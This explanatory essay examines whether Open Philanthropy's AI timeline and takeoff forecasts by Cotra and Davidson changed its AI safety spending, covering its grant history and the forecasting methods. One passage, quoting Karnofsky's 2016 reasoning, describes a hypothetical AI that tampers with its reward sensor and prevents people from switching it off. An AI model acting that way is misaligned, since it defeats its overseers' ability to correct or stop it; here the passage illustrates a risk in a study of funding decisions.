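# Did Open Philanthropy's AI timeline and takeoff reports change how much was spent on AI safety?

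## What were the forecast reports, and what would count as changing a budget?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Karnofsky began developing the offshoot in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, according to the notice for a public Q&A, *AMA* (2021), and it became independent in June 2017. GiveWell (2017) describes the early arrangement as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Tuna and Moskovitz have promised to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped them give over $4 billion so far.

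The grants cover causes as far apart as malaria, farm animals and housing policy. In 2015 they expanded to AI safety, which means efforts to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, such as its use in designing bioweapons or a loss of human control over it. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists worked on the subject at the time. Open Philanthropy soon dominated the field. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, excerpted on the index page *Open Philanthropy Project*, the organisation had "probably the majority of money in the field". That is a blogger's impression rather than a tally, but if it is roughly right, a change of mind at Open Philanthropy would have changed the resources of the whole field.

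### The four reports

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff published four long reports on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first three are about timelines, meaning how likely such AI is to arrive in each year, or about how its arrival would affect the economy. The last is about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it.

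Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst, wrote the first, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and its evolution as yardsticks, and asked when somebody could afford it. She gave her bottom line in an interview of late 2020, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*: a 12–15% chance by 2036, a median of about 2055, and a 70–80% chance within the century. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity, and its interviewer introduced Open Philanthropy as its largest donor.)

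Tom Davidson wrote the other three. The first, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), based its forecast on the record of other technologies and research programmes, not on how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* gives his central estimate as an 8% chance by 2036 of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task at human level. Three months later, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examined whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate it would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at the recent rate of about 3%. Davidson judged such rapid growth plausible if AI could replace human workers in most jobs.

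Davidson's last report in the set, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), estimates how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. He estimated a fast transition. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, AI capabilities are likely to increase a thousandfold in a single year at some point within 15 years.

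Cotra relied heavily on one companion study, Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power of the human brain, and Davidson built on another, David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth.

The reports were all in-house research. Where people call them "commissioned", the word can only mean that leaders requested them from their own employees, as in the Astral Codex Ten review's description of Open Philanthropy asking Cotra for hers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that at the start her audience was "mostly myself and Holden", and that colleagues outside a small set of decision makers often did not read one another's reports. She had an internal draft by November 2019, most of a year before the public saw anything. Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, could therefore have been influenced by her conclusions while she was still working them out. The reports never became official doctrine.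 In a 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy said that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its programme staff often disagreed.

### What the research was for

Open Philanthropy called this kind of project a worldview investigation. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky restated the plan, which was to find debatable beliefs that strongly influenced the organisation's choice of causes, examine the arguments on each side, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a non-trivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wrote that "we'd consider it a major benefit if we either changed our minds" or changed the minds of people who disagreed.

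Open Philanthropy studied AI timelines when it did because of decisions about its budget. In 2016, Karnofsky had argued, based on conversations with technical advisers, that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. That estimate helped make AI a priority for senior staff. By 2018 and early 2019, Cotra told 80,000 Hours, the organisation hoped to expand towards its donors' peak rate of giving and had to decide which causes would get the increase. It also wanted to defer less to advisers. Timelines seemed to her the most urgent of the empirical questions that "could impact where the budget went".

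Karnofsky called the investigations crucial to deciding how to divide capital between long-termist giving, which aims to improve civilisation's distant prospects, and near-termist giving, which aims to help people and animals alive now or soon. He also called them crucial to choosing among causes within the long-termist share. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, he again presented the finished reports as relevant to the organisation's "future funding priorities". The person with the most say over the money had therefore stated an intention to use the forecasts to allocate it before the results were public.

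Intending to be swayed by the research doesn't show that anyone was, though, and the way the project narrowed gives some reason for doubt. The team began with several questions about AI risk and ended with one: whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Open Philanthropy had been making grants since 2015 on the assumption that the answer was yes. Cotra also said that she had framed much of her report to persuade sceptical academics that substantial probabilities were reasonable, which is closer to advocacy than to inquiry. On the other hand, she said she spent the early phase reading the advisers' arguments and finding faults in them, and she ended with a lower number than she started with.

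### The counterfactual question

Whether the reports changed spending can depend on which of two hypothetical scenarios we compare actual spending with.

The actual budget can be compared with what it would have been in two hypothetical cases. In the first, nobody wrote the reports, and Karnofsky's 2016 figure of at least 10% by 2036 would presumably have remained the working assumption. Cotra's 12–15% is so close to that figure that a leader who trusted the old number had little reason to act differently. In the second, Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports but reached other conclusions, such as a 1% or 50% chance by 2036. The budget might have been almost the same without the reports but very different if they had reached other conclusions, so a steady budget is not enough to infer that the research had no influence.

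A budget can also change in three ways. The *level* is the total spent on AI safety. The *composition* is how funders divide that total among kinds of work, such as university fellowships that produce results in ten years and technical projects that produce them in two. The *pace* is how they spread the spending over time. A change in pace is easy to mistake for a change in level. For example, a funder might plan to give $1 billion to a cause over 30 years, or about $33 million a year. If a forecast leads it to believe that the crucial period is further off, it might instead give $10 million a year for the first decade and $45 million a year for the next two. The total would still be $1 billion, but someone who looked only at the first decade would see a 70% cut.

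Open Philanthropy itself used the reasoning in this invented example. Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI to cluster five to ten years before transformative AI, since earlier work might have no lasting effect and later work would compete with a lot of other money. On that view, the date in a timelines report would first affect when to spend.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

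If spending on AI safety rose in the years around the reports, one explanation could be *influence*, meaning that leaders read the conclusions, or heard them in draft, and moved money accordingly. Another is *justification*, meaning that leaders had already chosen their course on other grounds and the reports helped them defend it to staff, critics and prospective allies. A third is *common cause*, meaning that something else drove both the research and the spending, without either necessarily affecting the other. Possible causes include progress in AI, Karnofsky's long-standing convictions and the donors' plans for their fortune. The donors' plans can raise budgets whatever any forecaster concludes. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) describes Good Ventures as approaching the rate of spending needed to meet its founders' wish to spend down their fortune.

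| Explanation | Order of events | Direction of change | Response to an unwelcome conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Budget plans change after staff reach their conclusions | Money follows the finding: earlier dates bring more or faster spending, later dates less or slower | Leaders revise the plan |
| Justification | Leaders settle the plan, and the report follows | Spending keeps to its earlier course whatever the finding | Leaders set the finding aside or read it so that it fits |
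| Common cause | Research and spending both follow a third event, in either order | Spending moves with the third factor, even against the finding | Leaders may accept the finding, but the budget waits on the third factor |

If progress in AI caused both the reports and the rise in Open Philanthropy's spending, other funders who ignored the reports should also have raised their spending at about the same time.

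Each of these tests has flaws. Comparing the order of events looks simplest, but the first report's possible influence has to be dated from its internal draft of November 2019 or earlier. And Karnofsky wrote that the organisation planned to maintain its current level of giving in 2020 while it built up its research on priorities, so all three explanations would lead us to expect flat spending that year.

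The direction of change is also hard to interpret, because a forecast can have two opposing effects. Before the project, Cotra had guessed at a 20 or 25% chance by 2036. Her model led her to lower that to 12–15%, which she told 80,000 Hours was "numerically an update toward longer timelines". But the work also made the prospect feel "more real" and left her more frightened. It is hard to say whether a budget should follow the lower estimate or the greater fear.

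The last test, the reaction to unwelcome conclusions, separates influence from justification better than the other two because it is the only one where the two explanations imply opposite behaviour. But there are few cases to apply it to, because the reports mostly agreed with what leaders already believed. The closest to an exception is Davidson's 8%, which is lower than Karnofsky's 10% for the same year. Even these figures don't directly contradict each other, since Davidson was forecasting general intelligence and Karnofsky transformative impact.

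More than one explanation can also be true at once. The donors' wealth might determine total spending, while a timelines report changes how that money is divided.

### How a forecast can change minds and leave the budget alone

Open Philanthropy took its forecasts seriously, but for several reasons they may not have changed how much it spent on AI safety.

The finding may not cross a threshold that would change the decision. If a 10% chance by 2036 was enough to make AI a priority, then finding a 12–15% chance gives leaders better grounds for the same decision.

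The forecast was also only one of many inputs. Cotra described three ways to divide money among rival worldviews: in proportion to how plausible each seems, entirely to the one under which the most is at stake, or according to the bargain their adherents would have struck before learning the facts. She favoured a mixture. Timelines have no obvious role in the first method, but they matter in the other two. For example, she suggested agreeing in advance that the long-termist share should grow if AI risk proved larger or more tractable than expected. Staff also considered factors that don't involve timelines, such as whether a programme yields feedback in time to correct mistakes.

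The most concrete obstacle in 2020 was a lack of things to fund. A year's spending can be written as

spending = min(*B*, *G*),

where *B* is the amount leaders are willing to spend and *G* is the total value of the grants that staff can find above the funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar that a grant must reach. When *G* is smaller than *B*, raising *B* does nothing. Cotra placed the long-termist side of the organisation firmly in that position. It was finding "substantially fewer giving opportunities than we would like", she told 80,000 Hours, because the fields were so small. A forecast could still raise *G*. Earlier dates might make a borderline AI grant look better than the alternatives and lift it over the bar, or the report might draw researchers into the field who would later apply for money. Effects of that sort take years to appear and would be hard to tell apart from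 the field's general growth.

Cotra gave an example of research that left near-term spending plans unchanged because staff were still struggling to find enough suitable grantees. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much good its last long-termist dollar would do, since in theory it should fund anything better than that and save the rest. She estimated that faster vaccine and antiviral development, which could absorb very large sums, would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved in expectation. In practice, this meant spending billions of dollars to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly. She thought this was quite a good price, since $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's economic output, and the estimate made her more confident that a large long-termist budget could be put to use.

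## Why did Open Philanthropy fund AI safety before the reports existed?

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, about five years before it published Cotra's report. It explained why in a cause report that year and in several posts Karnofsky wrote in 2016. In those posts, he gave his own forecast, the 10% estimate, and said how much of his plan depended on it.

### The first look, in 2015

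Open Philanthropy's staff were familiar with AI risk before they had a programme on it. In 2011, people at GiveWell were already talking to the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small nonprofit focused on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a "shallow investigation", the organisation's term for a brief look at whether a cause deserved more research. The staff first tried to find out why so few mainstream computer scientists had engaged with the arguments about AI risk, then paused to wait for a conference on the topic held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston.

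AI safety was then a tiny field. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, and about 300 applicants had asked for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy joined Musk in funding these grants.

Open Philanthropy's staff had little evidence about timing. They cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs as well as a typical person, but they hadn't vetted the answers and didn't know how much weight to give them. They guessed that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. This was a reason to wait, since better-informed people might later do the important work anyway. But they argued that a research field takes years to mature and that some risks might come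 sooner. They concluded that extreme uncertainty and very large stakes together favoured preparing.

So in 2015 the case for getting involved did not depend on advanced AI arriving by a particular date. The staff listed how soon it might arrive as a question for further research, which Cotra later took up.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

By May 2016 Karnofsky planned to make AI a major priority for the year. He explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same main title as the cause report. He applied Open Philanthropy's criteria for comparing causes: importance (how many people a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether more work would help).

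Karnofsky thought the cause was important mainly because of two dangers. People might misuse transformative AI to seize power or cause destruction, or a capable system might do great harm while pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and to stop anyone from switching the system off. Only a sophisticated system would find that strategy, so earlier tests could suggest the design was safe. Karnofsky thought a catastrophe of this kind was unlikely overall. But he thought the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's US policy work that they more than made up for a discount such as "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years".

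The cause also looked neglected. Musk had turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size who focused on the risks. The few organisations in the field had little contact with mainstream machine-learning researchers.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical safety work done in the 2010s would probably be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case his objection was much weaker, and conversations about specific technical problems had persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing however long transformative AI took.

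The timeline therefore supported two of the three parts of the argument. A much lower estimate would have weakened the case for the field's importance and brought back part of the old objection about tractability, but the field would have been just as neglected.

### Where the 10% came from

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he was "fairly (not highly) confident" that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more.

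Karnofsky relied most on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They tried to list the "core open problems" of AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy hosted a meeting of the three advisers and three other early-career researchers, and the six kept refining the list. It did not seem especially long, and many of the problems might turn out to share solutions. Transformative AI would have looked remote if the list had been long and varied, with problems that clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky combined the participants' personal guesses and got a probability of 10% or higher.

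Recent progress in deep learning, the training of large layered networks on data, made this more believable. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% to 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs that were similarly general, would be enough for transformative AI.

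He gave less weight to surveys, because he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. The survey he considered most useful implied a 10% chance of machines that could do most jobs by 2024, using the median answer, or by 2034, using the mean. He also found attempts to predict when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power largely uninformative. Cotra's report, the first of the four, used a much more elaborate version of that approach, so it developed a line of evidence that had played only a small part in the original decision.

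The estimate's weakness is that outsiders could not check it, as Karnofsky himself acknowledged. He said that the advisers were close friends of his, fairly junior and not representative of their field, and that most of the discussions were undocumented. Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to discuss its plans, which led to 25 conversations. It found fewer strong sceptics than expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. In a later essay, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the estimate "felt very bold at the time".

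### A condition on how much, not on whether

Karnofsky wrote that if he had not believed there was a nontrivial chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI "would probably still be a focus area", but that holding this view was important to prioritising the cause as highly as he planned to. He repeated the point in the companion post for the case where the chance was negligible. He reasoned that philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, especially when it builds up organisations and fields, so a funder should treat even a 20-year horizon as urgent.

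The level of effort therefore explicitly depended on the estimate. With a lower one, Open Philanthropy would still have had an AI programme, but a smaller one, which is direct evidence that a forecast could affect how much the organisation did. Karnofsky's opinion also mattered in practice. *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that Open Philanthropy had deliberately built its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers when it chose causes and grants.

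His statement covers only what would happen if the probability were much lower. He did not say that he would spend more at 20% than at 10%, or how much he would cut at 2%. He was also thinking mostly of staff time rather than money for 2016. He described AI as a larger "bet" than any other focus area that year in senior staff time, which was scarcer than funds, and he doubted that he would find very large grants to make. In terms of the spending equation in the previous section, he was using staff time to raise *G*, the value of the good grants available. A lower estimate in 2016 would probably have reduced spending in later years, when the grants that those staff found came up for approval.

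### OpenAI and the Georgetown think tank

The first very large grant came in March 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. It would give $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this relationship rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It considered OpenAI and Google's DeepMind the two companies that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI with leading research and top talent. It thought that influence inside such a company might lead to more safety research there and make the subject more respectable elsewhere.

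Open Philanthropy also gave reasons for making the grant so much larger than its others in the field, and one concerned timelines. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, AI would be a disproportionately important cause and OpenAI would fairly likely be an extraordinarily important organisation. Even a modest probability of that happening is enough to justify the grant if the money would do far more good then than otherwise. The other reasons had less to do with timelines. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it wanted to be able to react to many possible futures. OpenAI also had plenty of other income, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder.

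Critics questioned the price. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a blog post, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined and suggested that OpenAI was getting an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei, who by then worked at OpenAI, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei was one of the three people whose judgement had most shaped the 10% estimate, which was part of the case for the grant. None of this shows that the published reasons were insincere.

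In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made a larger commitment, $55 million over five years, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That is $11 million a year, close to OpenAI's $10 million. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant the following month in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) mainly argued that governments would face more demands to act on AI if research kept progressing quickly, and that they would make better decisions with good advice. Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race.

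Much of the case for the grant concerned CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought his combination of government experience and attention to technological risk was unique, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

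Open Philanthropy gave no date or probability for transformative AI when it explained this grant, though it referred readers to its 2016 argument for the cause as a whole, which included the 10% estimate. It gave this sum at this time because of the opportunity and the man involved. It acknowledged that the grant might be premature because people still understood the risks and benefits of advanced AI poorly.

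Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) gives a more general reason why spending did not simply follow beliefs about timelines. Annual spending on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that shape AI's effects) varied greatly with the staff time available and the opportunities that turned up. Staff also often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would help or do harm. Suppose a grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20, which can be enough to push it below the funding bar even if transformative AI is coming soon.

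### What the early start rules out

The four reports cannot have caused the AI safety programme. By the time Cotra had an internal draft in November 2019, Open Philanthropy had already made AI a priority, developed a strategy and committed $85 million to two grantees, OpenAI and CSET. It had approved the OpenAI grant more than two and a half years before the draft, and the CSET grant ten months before.

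This fits the justification explanation, as does Karnofsky's 2016 prediction that a thorough investigation would support his figure. But he also named findings that would have led him to a much lower one, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems or lower guesses from his advisers. Someone who only wanted support for a settled decision would have had little reason to tell critics what would undermine it.

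The reports could still have changed the programme's size later. An estimate well below 10% would have removed one of the stated reasons for giving AI such high priority. A much higher estimate might have led to faster growth, although nothing Karnofsky wrote in 2016 committed him to that. His public estimate barely changed. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, he still put the chance by 2036 at more than 10%.

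The inquiry into timelines also began before Cotra's draft. In 2016 Karnofsky was already working on the question with advisers and planned to bring in more researchers, so some of the thinking behind the reports may have influenced grants years before anyone wrote them. Two comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post in which MIRI's co-founder asked for evidence about what the funder used to believe, support this. One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, said the funder had seen a non-trivial chance of human-level AI within two decades and had put considerable effort into preparing for it between 2016 and 2020. Another remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers, or at least worked with closely. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously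 but would not say so in public, for fear of attracting people to AI who would ignore the risks. Both commenters were recalling events from five or more years earlier, and nobody can check the talk. If the second account is accurate, though, people close to the funder were privately discussing shorter timelines before CSET received its grant.

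## How did the two timeline reports reach their dates?

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate depended on private conversations that outsiders could not check. Cotra instead set out a calculation, so that critics could change one of her numbers and see how the date changed. Cotra (2020) explains in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that the project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei had also helped to produce the 2016 figure, so although Cotra's conclusions were her own, they confirm Karnofsky's less strongly than those of someone with no connection to his estimate would have.

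Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* uses almost none of Cotra's inputs, which makes each report a useful check on the other.

### The computation a brain-like system would need

Cotra asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", a model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. She measured the computation required in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her reasons for treating computation as the main bottleneck. Researchers had proposed many deep-learning methods decades before they had enough computing power to make them work well, and larger training runs were producing fairly predictable gains. Computation is also much easier to measure than ideas or data.

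Nobody has ever trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as a yardstick and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She considered six answers, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
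| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback on stretches of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback on stretches of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback on stretches of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
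| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six estimates being much too low. For comparison, Google trained PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The lifetime and evolution anchors start from direct counts of operations. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. Cotra set the lifetime anchor's median about 10,000 times higher and still gave it little weight, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Taken at face value, the lifetime comparison would also have implied a substantial chance that systems no bigger than AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, could transform the world. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹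 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviewed criticisms of the evolution estimate and tried an alternative based on thermodynamics.

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. They come from one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

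Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of horizons of data that training requires, which grows with model size at a rate Cotra estimated from machine-learning theory and experiments.

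The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. For *F*, Cotra took her central estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplied it by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain. To estimate *P*, she noted that a typical network does 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. To keep up with human speech, reading and reactions, a model would need to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Those ranges imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

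The middle of the medium range for *H*, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. Epoch AI's median then implies about 10¹⁴ horizons of data. Multiplying the three gives

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model trained to answer customers' phone calls, for example, can learn most of what it needs from whether each sentence makes sense, so the horizon is short even though a call may last several minutes. She thought models trained this way could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, and then the feedback might take years to arrive. Since *H* multiplies everything else, the choice of *H* can change the total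 by many factors of ten.

### From a quantity of computation to a year

Cotra then projected three trends to estimate when somebody could pay for this much computation. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

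If algorithms also take two and a half years to halve the compute required, the trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5). Effective compute, or training compute adjusted for better algorithms, would then grow about 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a company spends $1 billion in 2025 on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 300 million times as much, or about 28 doublings. The company achieves 20 doublings by 2040, but by then it is spending about $200 billion on a single run, roughly 1% of the American economy, and its budget can no longer double every two years. The last eight doublings have to come from better algorithms and hardware, at 0.8 a year, which takes until about 2050. The company would finish in about 2040 with the short-horizon anchor and in about 2060 with the long-horizon anchor.

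Cotra's framework did not guarantee a date near the one Karnofsky already had, which is relevant to whether the report could have changed a budget. A researcher who used the same framework but was confident that short horizons were enough would have told him to expect transformative AI around 2040, while one who was confident in long horizons would have said 2060.

Cotra combined all the anchors and got about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The curve passes 10% in 2031, so a straight line from there to 2050 would give nearly 20% by 2036. Later in 2020, she gave 80,000 Hours a lower estimate of 12–15% by 2036 and a median of about 2055.

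Her reservations about the model probably explain part of the difference. She thought it overstated the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could cause delays even when the computation was affordable. She also thought it understated the chance of transformative AI in the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

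### A forecast from the record of failure

Davidson's first report starts with a much simpler idea. People have been trying and failing to build artificial general intelligence since a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. If each year counts as a trial that might have succeeded, the failures are evidence about how hard the problem is.

To use that evidence, a forecaster has to say how likely success seemed before there was any. Davidson called this the first-trial probability, here *f*: the chance that the very first trial would succeed, judged without knowing how any of them turned out. In the standard version of his model, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

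1 / (1/*f* + *n*),

and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson's central value of *f* for trials of one calendar year was 1/300. By the start of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success that year was 1/364, or about 0.3%. Over the 16 years to 2036 it was 16/379, or about 4%, and over the 80 years to 2100 it was 80/443, or about 18%.

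Laplace's rule of succession sets *f* at one half, which would give almost 20% by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 the new field had a 50% chance of building general intelligence in its first year, which Davidson thought was absurd. He chose *f* by looking at comparable efforts, including ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had tried to build and mathematical conjectures that took years to resolve. He called the priors "semi-informative" because they use some evidence about the difficulty of such problems but none about neural networks.

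The long run of failures has little effect on the forecast. With *f* at 1/300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 would give 4.8% by 2036, compared with 4.2%. Changing *f* to 1/100 would more than double the forecast, to about 9%, and changing it to 1/1,000 would cut it to 1.5%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on which past projects are judged to resemble AI, because that judgment determines *f*.

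Davidson also tried measuring trials by effort. In one version, each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done counts as a trial. In another, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest system does. AI research was growing quickly, so these versions have several trials per year, which raises the forecast for the near future. After weighing the alternatives, he settled on a chance of about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

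Davidson and Cotra therefore roughly agreed about the next 16 years but differed widely on the whole century, for which Cotra gave 78%. They differed because computation in Cotra's model keeps getting cheaper until developers can afford the amount that even the more demanding anchors require, while in the calendar-year version of Davidson's model, each year of failure makes success the next year slightly less likely. Their near-term agreement mattered more for Open Philanthropy's budget, because Karnofsky's case for giving AI high priority depended on the chance of transformative AI within about 20 years.

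### Whether brains are a guide to machines

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in an essay in December 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that we can't use the computation in a brain, or in the evolution of one, to estimate how much a machine will need. Similarly, a pigeon's energy use would be a poor guide to when people could build an aeroplane. He later claimed that timelines like Cotra's controlled which groups got Open Philanthropy's money.

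The main reply came from a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. The commenter said that people had tried the same kind of reasoning in a few cases where they knew the answer, such as comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and that it "kinda sorta works". If human designs differ from nature's by a roughly similar factor in many fields, the brain gives at least a rough idea of what an artificial brain would require.

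The same commenter admitted that this was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". No obvious mechanism would keep the gap constant across fields, and the written support was an eight-page document. The commenter wanted a clear rule for what to measure, more examples, and a check on whether the gap had been the same in 1950 or 2000.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) highlights a criticism of the last of these by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated from such comparisons that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of the comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. But Cotra's model counts progress from 2020, and at her assumed rate, 20 years of better algorithms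 cuts the required computation by a factor of about 250, almost as large as the whole estimated gap between 2020 algorithms and the brain. The criticism applies to where algorithms started, not to how fast they improved afterwards or to her estimate of how much data a large model needs, which came from experiments on real networks.

Karnofsky conceded more when he defended the report. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he had already called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. In a follow-up on the same blog, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had pointed out, but argued that the method was still useful for setting bounds. The biological analogy doesn't have to be as accurate to set a bound as it does to give an exact date. If engineers find better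 methods than evolution did, they will need less computation than the evolution anchor assumes, and so will finish sooner.

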